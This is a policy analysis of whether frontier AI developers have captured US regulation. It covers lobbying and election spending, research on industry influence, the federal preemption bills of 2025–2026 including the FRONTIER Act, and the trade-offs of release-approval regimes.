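The state laws for frontier developers cost the largest companies very little. This may be because legislators thought light rules were better, or because the companies got the rules they wanted. Critics who suspect capture disagree about what the companies want. Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that burden its rivals. Many supporters of regulation accuse the industry of seeking fewer and weaker rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

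Lobbying alone doesn't prove capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Both parts are hard to show. The researchers asked AI policy experts what regulation should achieve and heard 14 different goals, and people who disagree about the goal will disagree about whether companies have subverted it.

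### What experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

Experts in 15 interviews named agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. Experts named lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13 interviews, and the industry's influence over academic research in 10. Experts in nine interviews discussed the control of information. For example, OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

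Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said developers weren't seeking protection because they hadn't yet made their products commercially successful. The other said regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant to "billion-dollar training runs". The first argument no longer holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic now compete for business customers, but the argument about training costs has grown stronger.

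A former congressional staffer described a more plausible way for a large company to burden its rivals, which is to have legislators write its existing practices into law. However, Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company that wanted a strict law to hold back its rivals would have no reason to weaken it privately.

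Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about their influence. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any state passed a frontier safety law. Company staff were not interviewed, which removed an obvious source of bias but also left out the people who knew best what companies were asking for.

### A hundred news articles

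Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, reached a much bleaker conclusion and urged policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They compiled a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, in five categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations |
| Conflicting involvement | Officials who take industry jobs or own shares in the companies |
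| Market influence | Industry groups that set standards, recruiting small businesses to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws, retaliation against whistleblowers |
| Influence on knowledge and public debate | Funding research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its risks |

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They tested the list on 25 from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered three periods around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two members of the team read each article separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

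Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of the mechanisms and found at least one in all but 11 articles. The most frequent categories were influence on public debate and elusion of law. They also found narratives that justified what the companies wanted in 49 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12. None of the eleven recurring narratives they identified is an argument for stricter rules.

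The totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the private forum but in only 3 percent of those from Reuters. Much of this gap surely comes from what each source covers. News agencies report lawsuits, fines and speeches, while much lobbying happens in meetings that no reporter attends.

The results also depended on the coders' judgment. Before discussing their differences, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. For example, one coder labelled an article about a partnership between the French AI developer Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government. The other did not, and the team dropped the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat.

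The categories are also broader than most definitions of capture. A company that breaks a privacy law, for example, hasn't necessarily influenced the people who write or enforce it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify what caused it. Their work is a good catalogue of tactics, but the 249 instances can't show that companies got the rules they wanted.

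### Can safety work help companies avoid rules?

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use their own safety work to argue for voluntary standards instead of binding ones, which is a less obvious way to oppose regulation than complaining about red tape.

Their main example is evaluations, the tests developers use to check whether a model has dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, such as a promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability. But they also say the science is too young for detailed laws. In 2024 Amodei wrote, in Anthropic's response to California's SB 1047, that the science's immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. More research then makes the voluntary system look more credible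 but doesn't necessarily bring binding rules closer.

The companies could be right on both counts, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's decisions and still be too unreliable to establish whether the company has broken the law. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety work is useless or insincere. They infer its effect on regulation from what companies wrote, and their argument would be stronger with evidence that legislators had abandoned a rule because of that work.

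California's SB 53 partly supports the claim that AI companies have captured the rules written for them. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, which looks like self-regulation with the state's approval. But a company that breaks its own framework now risks a fine, so the voluntary commitments became the basis for a binding law instead of preventing one.

### What companies tell federal agencies

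The theory of information capture predicts that companies will use what they know about their models to overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this theory in November.

American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite anyone to comment. Tran and colleagues collected the comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI that ten federal agencies had issued. They left out comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which reduced the set from 13,698 comments to 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared its results with 107 comments that people had marked by hand.

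Businesses were the largest group of commenters, with 709 comments, but they cited less evidence than any other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Businesses mostly cited websites.

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Since many of these associations represent the same companies, Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies describing their experience and associations making the legal case.

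They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 commenters made 55 percent of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses.

This is good evidence that companies don't overwhelm agencies with technical studies in public comments. It's weak evidence about their overall influence, because a company that can meet an official privately doesn't need to cite studies. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether comments changed any rules, since many of the proposals have not become regulations. They cite research by Alexander Love on 854 other federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may discuss a comment mainly to protect themselves in court. But Tran and colleagues also cite earlier work that found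 businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

### Lobbying in Washington

Spending on AI lobbying has risen quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, a record, led by Microsoft, Meta and Google. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

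Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, again more than OpenAI, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

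Sacks is therefore right that Anthropic lobbies heavily for its age, but older companies spend far more. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. Anthropic spent roughly $3.6 million in the first half of the year, though Meta also lobbies on matters other than AI.

Figures on lobbying spending don't show what a company asked for. Axios listed export controls among Anthropic's main lobbying subjects between April and June. Anthropic might have wanted tighter limits on selling chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors. But in June the government also used export controls to restrict Anthropic's own models, and the company had a strong reason to lobby against that.

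### The 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also paid for two rival networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Anthropic ($40 million to its affiliate, Public First Action); Amodei ($1 million) |
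| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Not all of the donors' money went to campaigns. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its donation on elections. Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Public First Action gave $3 million to a group supporting Bores. Both reports can be true if the $3 million came from another donor or from a donation without that condition.

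Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, slightly less than the table does. Either figure is more than a quarter of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on 68 congressional seats in the whole election cycle, a total reported in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

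Bores's loss in the June primary looks like a success for Leading the Future, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The spending came too late to affect the RAISE Act, whose final amendments the governor had signed in March. It may still have discouraged other legislators from writing AI bills, but that effect is hard to study because there is no way to count the bills they decided against writing.

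The networks mostly avoided close races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, largely in safe seats, which makes more sense as a way to gain goodwill than as a way to change who wins. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

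Neither network has achieved much with its spending so far. Leading the Future wants federal law to override state AI laws, but the RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January 2027. Public First spent most heavily on a candidate who lost.

### What companies asked for and what the laws say

Comparing requests with finished laws gives better evidence than counting money. Three cases have a clear enough record:

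| Law | What companies asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Google asked in 2021 for open-source software to be outside the law | The EU exempted free and open-source systems, except in high-risk and certain other uses |
| California's SB 1047 | A coalition that includes Meta and IBM asked for open-source exceptions throughout; Anthropic wanted a less prescriptive law; much of the industry opposed the bill | The governor vetoed it |
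| California's SB 53 | The earlier objections to SB 1047 were still on record | Legislators dropped the ban on unsafe releases and the audits, but gave open-weight developers no general exemption |

Google got much of what it asked for in Europe. But many small developers also rely on open-source software, so legislators had their own reasons to protect it. Some challengers also lobbied for exemptions. Two experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who joined Mistral and pressed for looser European rules. The final AI Act still did not exempt the most capable open-weight models.

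SB 1047 is the clearest case of companies resisting regulation. AI Now Institute notes that much of the industry fought the bill even though it covered only a narrow class of advanced models. Companies that had praised the idea of safety testing opposed a bill that would have required it. But opponents could support testing and still object to the bill's ban on releases or its liability for developers who fine-tuned other companies' models.

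New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction as California's law. The final version has lighter duties and lower fines, which benefited large companies, but smaller ones also benefited because the full duties now apply to fewer developers.

Softer rules don't always help small companies. An article in Tech Policy Press criticised proposed European changes that would make it easier to use sensitive personal data to train AI. It argued that small companies would struggle to document what counts as "appropriate" safeguards, while dominant companies could process such data on a large scale.

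### Burdening rivals or weakening the rules?

There are far more recorded attempts to weaken rules than to use them against rivals. The experts mostly feared weak rules, all the narratives in the news articles were for lighter ones, and companies mainly asked for exemptions or less detail in SB 1047 and the EU AI Act. Ball likewise writes that large technology companies have tended to exploit existing regulations instead of seeking new barriers.

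Anthropic is the most likely exception, because it pays for campaigns in favour of stricter rules. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Some members of Congress share this suspicion. The best evidence for it is Amodei's support for testing models before release, since a delay could hurt a developer with one product more than one with several. But no state has adopted such a requirement, and in 2024 Anthropic asked California for a less prescriptive law, which a company mainly interested in blocking rivals would have had little reason to do.

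The comparison probably understates attempts to burden rivals. A company that complains about regulation is easy to identify, but one that wants to raise its rivals' costs will talk about safety, as a sincere company would. None of the 27 mechanisms Birhane and colleagues looked for specifically describes a company asking for a rule because its competitors can't afford to comply. The people who read news articles for the study could have counted such a request as lobbying, but only if an article had reported the motive.

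Moving legal duties from companies that build general-purpose AI models to the businesses that use them can weaken the rules for developers while increasing the burden on smaller companies. Wei and colleagues heard that some developers wanted legislators to make this change. Suppose a developer could test a model once for $2 million, or 1,000 businesses could each spend $10,000 testing it themselves. Moving the duty would save the developer $2 million and cost its customers $10 million. Large suppliers might gain further if businesses became warier of buying from start-ups, as European websites did with small vendors in 2018.

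This is the form of capture that should worry both sides of the debate, because it can look like deregulation and still favour incumbents. But the only evidence that companies want it is one expert's account, and the state frontier laws do the opposite by putting the duties on large developers.

### Would the laws have been different without lobbying?

No study has observed what AI laws would contain if companies had not tried to influence them. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for evidence-based regulation, which resembles Amodei's argument that the science was too young. Newsom may have accepted the industry's reasoning, reached the same view independently, or used it to justify a decision made for other reasons.

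Comparing bills that companies lobbied on with bills they ignored wouldn't settle whether lobbying weakens bills. Suppose legislators weaken six of every ten strict bills and two of every ten mild ones, whatever companies do. If companies lobby only on the strict bills, those bills will be weakened three times as often as the rest, even though the lobbying had no effect. The comparison could also miss real influence, because a legislator who expects industry opposition may write a mild bill from the start, which then passes unchanged.

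Dated drafts of the rules would help show whether companies influenced them, especially alongside the letters and amendments that companies sent between drafts. If a sentence from a company's letter appeared in the next draft, and nobody else had asked for it, that would be strong evidence of influence. It still wouldn't prove capture, because the company might have pointed out a real mistake.

The best evidence against complete capture is that the duties on large developers have grown while lobbying has reached record levels. The largest developers may have accepted Illinois's independent audits because they can easily afford them. Their letters to Illinois legislators should show whether they also asked for the same audits of smaller competitors.

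## Does one national AI law help small companies or large ones?

Most of the large technology companies want Congress to preempt state AI laws, such as Illinois's audit requirement, with a federal law. Supporters say this would help small companies most, because a start-up can't afford to keep up with fifty sets of rules. Opponents say it would free the largest companies from the only frontier safety laws that American legislators have passed, and that one national rule-maker is easier to capture than fifty state ones.

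A federal law can set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones, or it can bar states from requiring more than it does. Congress can also override state laws without replacing them, and it tried this first.

### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In 2025 the Republicans' budget package included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, states could not have enforced laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but could have kept laws that promoted AI. Automated decision systems include software that screens job applicants, so the moratorium would have reached far beyond frontier models. Negotiators cut it to five years, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

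By November, Republicans were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so a national rule still required an act of Congress.

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about how people sell or use AI. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, the override would have ended after three years to force Congress to revisit the subject. The draft's audits would also have ended then unless Congress renewed them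 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The industry opposition is some evidence that the large companies did not write the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought Congress should pass it only with a narrower override and stronger federal powers.

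Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. These are the three proposals:

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal duties in their place | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Those that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | None | Ten years, later five |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Those that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Reports, safety frameworks, audits every six months | Three years |
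| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Those that impose duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting for frontier AI | Reports, safety frameworks, yearly audits, continuing assessment of the very largest developers | No end date |

The July bill would therefore block fewer state laws, but permanently. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected to the lack of an end date.

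LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as still in committee in September. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, when any bill that hasn't passed will lapse. House plans from late November would keep stronger state laws, making the federal law a minimum.

### Which developers would the federal bills cover?

All the frontier laws and bills cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but they differ in how they treat smaller developers. The June draft exempted any company with revenue of $50 million or less, even from the basic duties of reporting on new models and serious incidents. It applied the full duties, including a published safety framework and audits, only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The state laws have no such exemption for small companies.

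The July bill mainly counts what a company spends on developing AI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion, counting affiliates and looking back 36 months. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Four invented developers, all with a model above the compute threshold, show the difference:

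| Revenue | Spent on AI development | State laws | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $400 million | Basic duties | None | Basic duties |
| $100 million | $2 billion | Basic duties | Basic duties | Full duties |
| $600 million | $800 million | Full duties | Full duties | Basic duties |
| $20 billion | $15 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties and continuing assessment |

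The third company, which has just crossed the states' revenue threshold, gains most from the July bill. If each audit cost $2 million, the June draft's two audits a year would take 0.67 percent of its revenue, compared with 0.02 percent for the company with $20 billion in revenue. It would need no audits under the July bill.

The second company loses, but counting spending partly addresses the complaint that revenue thresholds exempt well-funded developers. The July bill also lets Commerce Department officials raise the thresholds by rule, but not lower them. As compute gets cheaper, officials could keep small companies exempt without waiting for Congress.

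### Would one law save start-ups money?

The sponsors base their argument on the cost of differing state laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Peters contrasts the bill's uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork", and Representative Scott Franklin says the bill lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Neither that announcement nor the answers from Trahan's office give a figure for what the patchwork costs a start-up. The RegData studies can't provide one because they exclude state laws.

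The number of state laws is also a poor guide to the burden on a start-up, which depends on how many of those laws require it to do something. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025, but they included a North Dakota law against stalking people with an AI-powered robot.

Trahan's office named five state laws that the June draft would affect. Three are the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, whose full duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The fourth, California's SB 942, requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. Only the fifth, California's AB 2013, applies to developers of every size. It requires them to publish a high-level summary of their training data.

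Overriding AB 2013, which requires a summary of training data, would have helped small developers, although the summary is probably one of the less expensive duties in any AI law. The July bill most likely does not override it, since such a summary has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, audits or incidents. The bill does override the three laws that already exempt start-ups from nearly everything, so in its final form it would do very little for the companies its sponsors talk about.

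The cost of a patchwork also depends on how the laws differ. If one set of precautions satisfies every state, a company pays only to meet the strictest law. Suppose that complying with three laws separately would cost $1 million, $1.5 million and $2 million. A company pays $2 million if its programme for the most expensive law covers all three, but $4.5 million if each state requires separate work. The frontier laws are close to the first case. A developer that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

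One national law on the use of AI could help small companies more than large ones. A 2024 Lawfare article noted that Colorado had passed a law requiring many businesses, including ones outside the AI industry, to assess their algorithms for bias. If ten states each required a different $20,000 assessment, a start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend $200,000, or 4 percent of its revenue. A single national assessment would cut that to 0.4 percent. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, all ten assessments would cost only 0.004 percent.

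So the start-up argument applies most strongly to the laws that both 2026 bills would leave in place. The 2025 moratorium would have removed many of them without giving job applicants and other affected people anything in return.

The June draft might even have created a new legal cost. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws don't separate developing a model from using it. A rule about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, while a rule that required changes to a model's training might not have. Courts would have had to settle such questions, and a start-up is less able than Google to pay for a lawsuit or wait for the result.

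### Is one rule-maker easier to capture than fifty?

Having many rule-makers protects the public better against weak rules, but it also gives companies more chances to get a rule that hurts their rivals. Suppose that ten states are too big for AI developers to ignore, and that an industry has an independent 10 percent chance of capturing the rule-maker in each. To get weak rules everywhere, it must capture all ten, and the chance of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. To get a burdensome rule that shuts out competitors, it may need only one, and the chance of capturing at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With a single national rule-maker, the chance is 10 percent in both cases.

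The true figures are less extreme because states aren't independent. The same companies lobby in all of them, and legislators copy each other's bills. But most recorded lobbying on AI has aimed at weaker rules, and several rule-makers are safer than one against that kind of lobbying.

Outside audits would have disappeared with SB 1047 if California had been the only place to make such rules. Illinois later required them, and both federal bills include them. Virginia considered licensing independent verifiers but settled for a study. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories trying out different approaches. Outsiders can also judge a rule more easily when a neighbouring state does something else, which is how economists learned that federal control kept air fares high.

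States can also copy weaker rules, as New York did when it adopted California's narrower definition of a large developer. A state that writes a strict rule can end up setting it for the whole country, because developers will rarely train separate models for separate states. Voters in other states have no say over that state's legislature. The Lawfare article made a similar argument for a federal law on model development, and it is a fair one, since one big state's power over a national industry is also concentrated.

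A national regulator might also have more expertise than the states do. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, up from $15 million and far more than any state is likely to spend. An agency with its own technical staff is harder to mislead, although lobbyists would also have only one agency to influence. Under both bills, Commerce would license the private auditors. The July bill would require a yearly report to Congress on whether those auditors were independent of the industry.

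Trahan's office answers the capture objection by pointing out that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, so that Washington isn't "a single point of failure". It compares this arrangement to the Clean Air Act, but the comparison is only partly right. The Clean Air Act lets states set stricter limits on factory pollution than the federal ones, while the June draft would have let states enforce the federal rules but not set stricter ones. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft takes the existing floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling" (quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

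*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, and the June draft also leave a gap in state enforcement. While the US attorney general is suing a developer, no state may start its own case over the same violations, and any state case already under way must pause. A paused case can resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A federal attorney general who wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it, argue the case badly and lose, which would keep the state cases on hold.

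The July bill also gives the commerce secretary power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would expire after 45 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and no federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. These are much better protections than Anthropic had in June 2026. But the secretary must consult the official in charge of AI security and can then overrule them, so one person would still decide. Another administration might also cite export control instead of catastrophic risk.

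### What replaces state law?

The three versions of a national policy would have quite different effects:

| Version | Start-ups | Largest developers | Who could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal rule, with state laws overridden | Save the most | Have no American frontier safety law to follow | Few rule-makers are left, though officials keep older powers such as export control |
| Federal minimum | Still face differing state laws | Must meet the strictest state's rules | Weakening the rules means winning in Congress and in the states |
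| Federal maximum | Save only if the override reaches laws that cover them | Have one set of duties, as strict or as weak as Congress makes it | Congress and one agency |

Overriding state laws without replacing them would increase private companies' political influence the most. It might help market competition slightly by lowering start-ups' compliance costs, but these are a small part of what keeps new companies out of frontier AI. A federal minimum protects best against weak rules, but companies that have just crossed a state's threshold would bear part of its cost, and it would not stop one big state from imposing a burdensome rule.

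A federal maximum is the hardest to judge because its effects depend on its terms. The July bill puts stronger duties on the very largest developers than any state law does, so those companies would still face checks at first if it replaced the state laws. But if Congress later failed to update the law, or officials enforced it weakly, no state could step in, and the bill has no end date to force a new vote. The three-year limit in the June draft was a sensible answer to this problem, and it would also fit the narrower July bill.

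One supporter of the bill quoted by Capitol Releases wants Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. The July bill gives officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing auditors, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If the state laws stopped applying as soon as the bill took effect, the largest developers would temporarily have fewer duties than they have now.

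A Democratic Congress is more likely to prefer a minimum, but President Trump could veto it. If neither side gives way, the state laws will stay in force.

Congress could also help start-ups by overriding state AI laws only for companies below a certain size. Neither 2026 bill does this. One drawback is that a biased hiring tool harms applicants just as much when a small company makes it. But the exemption would give small companies the relief that supporters of preemption promise them, without giving any to the largest.

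## Do release approval and limits on open-weight models concentrate power?

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose information, and Illinois also requires audits, but none of them lets officials block a model's release. Amodei wants the federal government to be able to block the release of models that fail an outside assessment. Sacks thinks such a system would hobble American technology companies.

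### Disclosure, testing and approval

Suppose a developer finishes a model. Under a disclosure law, it must publish a report but can release the model the same day. If the law requires testing but not approval, the developer gives the model to testers, waits perhaps 30 days, and can then release it whatever the testers found. Under release approval, it can't release the model until an official approves.

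The rules differ most in what happens when officials do nothing:

| Rule | If officials do nothing | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer releases the model | Fine the developer for a false or missing report |
| Testing without approval | The developer releases the model after the test period | Warn the developer or publish the results |
| Emergency order | The model stays available | Order the developer to withdraw it, and give reasons |
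| Release approval | The model stays unreleased | Approve, refuse or delay |

Of these measures, only release approval lets officials hold up a model by doing nothing. An agency that is short of staff, or that dislikes a developer, can delay a release without making a decision that a court could review.

Testing can start to work like approval if officials have other ways to hurt a developer. After the export order of June 2026, a company whose tests went badly might not dare to release its model on day 31, even though the law allowed it.

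### What the FRONTIER Act would let officials do

The FRONTIER Act is mainly a disclosure bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill requires a frontier developer to publish a report on a new or substantially changed model before or at the time of its release, but nobody has to approve the report. A developer that already sells access to a model and decides to publish its weights must publish another report if that step calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

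One clause of the bill resembles a licensing requirement because it bars a large developer from building or running a frontier model unless it has filed a registration statement and paid a fee. But the statement covers only details such as the company's name, offices and main owners, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing it.

The commerce secretary's power to suspend a model comes closer to gatekeeping. It would apply when there is a present or impending risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The first order would last 45 days. Once it was issued, the developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide the outcome. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the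 maximum fine for disobeying would be $10 million per violation per day.

Courts could not review the first order, except on constitutional grounds, until the secretary issued a final one. A developer that asked for a hearing immediately might wait a month to see a judge. The June export order lasted 18 days, so an emergency order of the same length could end before any court decided whether it was lawful. The secretary could not issue a second order on the same facts, which limits abuse, but a suspension of a few weeks can badly damage a company with one product.

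### The Senate draft

A bill under negotiation in the Senate would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised what Reuters had learned from Senate aides and a lobbyist in September. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

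The senators had not published a text, so the most important detail, how the power to block would work, is missing. Every model might have to wait for permission, or the power could work like American merger control, where companies notify the government, wait 30 days and may then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or sue. The second version would give officials much less power to delay a model by doing nothing.

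The draft would cover only the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. A rule that burdens only these three companies doesn't shut out today's start-ups, but it would affect a challenger that later finished its first frontier model and had to go through the process without the leaders' experience.

The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said it could not take up a bill until after the November election. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own principles in October. They would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

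### What the government tests now

For now, federal testing is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine traces this process to the Biden administration.

The 30-day review in President Trump's June order is voluntary too, although an earlier draft would have made testing mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter, voluntary version. The order also bars using the review section to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order relies partly on classified tests run by the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Ropes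 & Gray (2026).

In August the White House showed companies the details of its AI framework. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and didn't clearly define which models were advanced or risky enough to count. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know what it contained.

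This secrecy favours incumbents. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended the August meeting, so they know roughly what officials look for, while a newcomer would have to guess. Exempting open-weight models works against this advantage, because only closed developers face the delay. That exemption may not last. Officials told companies in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

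Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the government can test it without the developer's cooperation. In July the American and British AI institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which tested a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. One test measured how well the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

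### The case against a gatekeeper

Sacks's main objection to an approval agency is delay. Kahn reported that he warned of "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". If an agency could test five models a month and developers submitted six, the backlog would grow by one a month. After a year, 12 models would be waiting, and a new arrival would wait about 2.4 months (12 ÷ 5). That is a long delay when the best open-weight models trail the leading models by about three months. A company with older models could keep selling them while it waited, but a start-up with only one model would earn nothing until that model was approved.

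Sacks argues that Chinese developers would avoid such delays. Kahn replies that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. This shows that China is willing to regulate AI, but labelling rules don't delay releases, so Kahn's reply only partly answers Sacks.

Others worry more about dependence on a few AI developers than about delay. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned in 2023 that if campaigns about AI's dangers succeeded, a small number of companies would control the technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that restricting access to powerful AI makes society depend on the few who hold it, so that one failure or theft does more harm. They would rather prepare society to withstand misuse.

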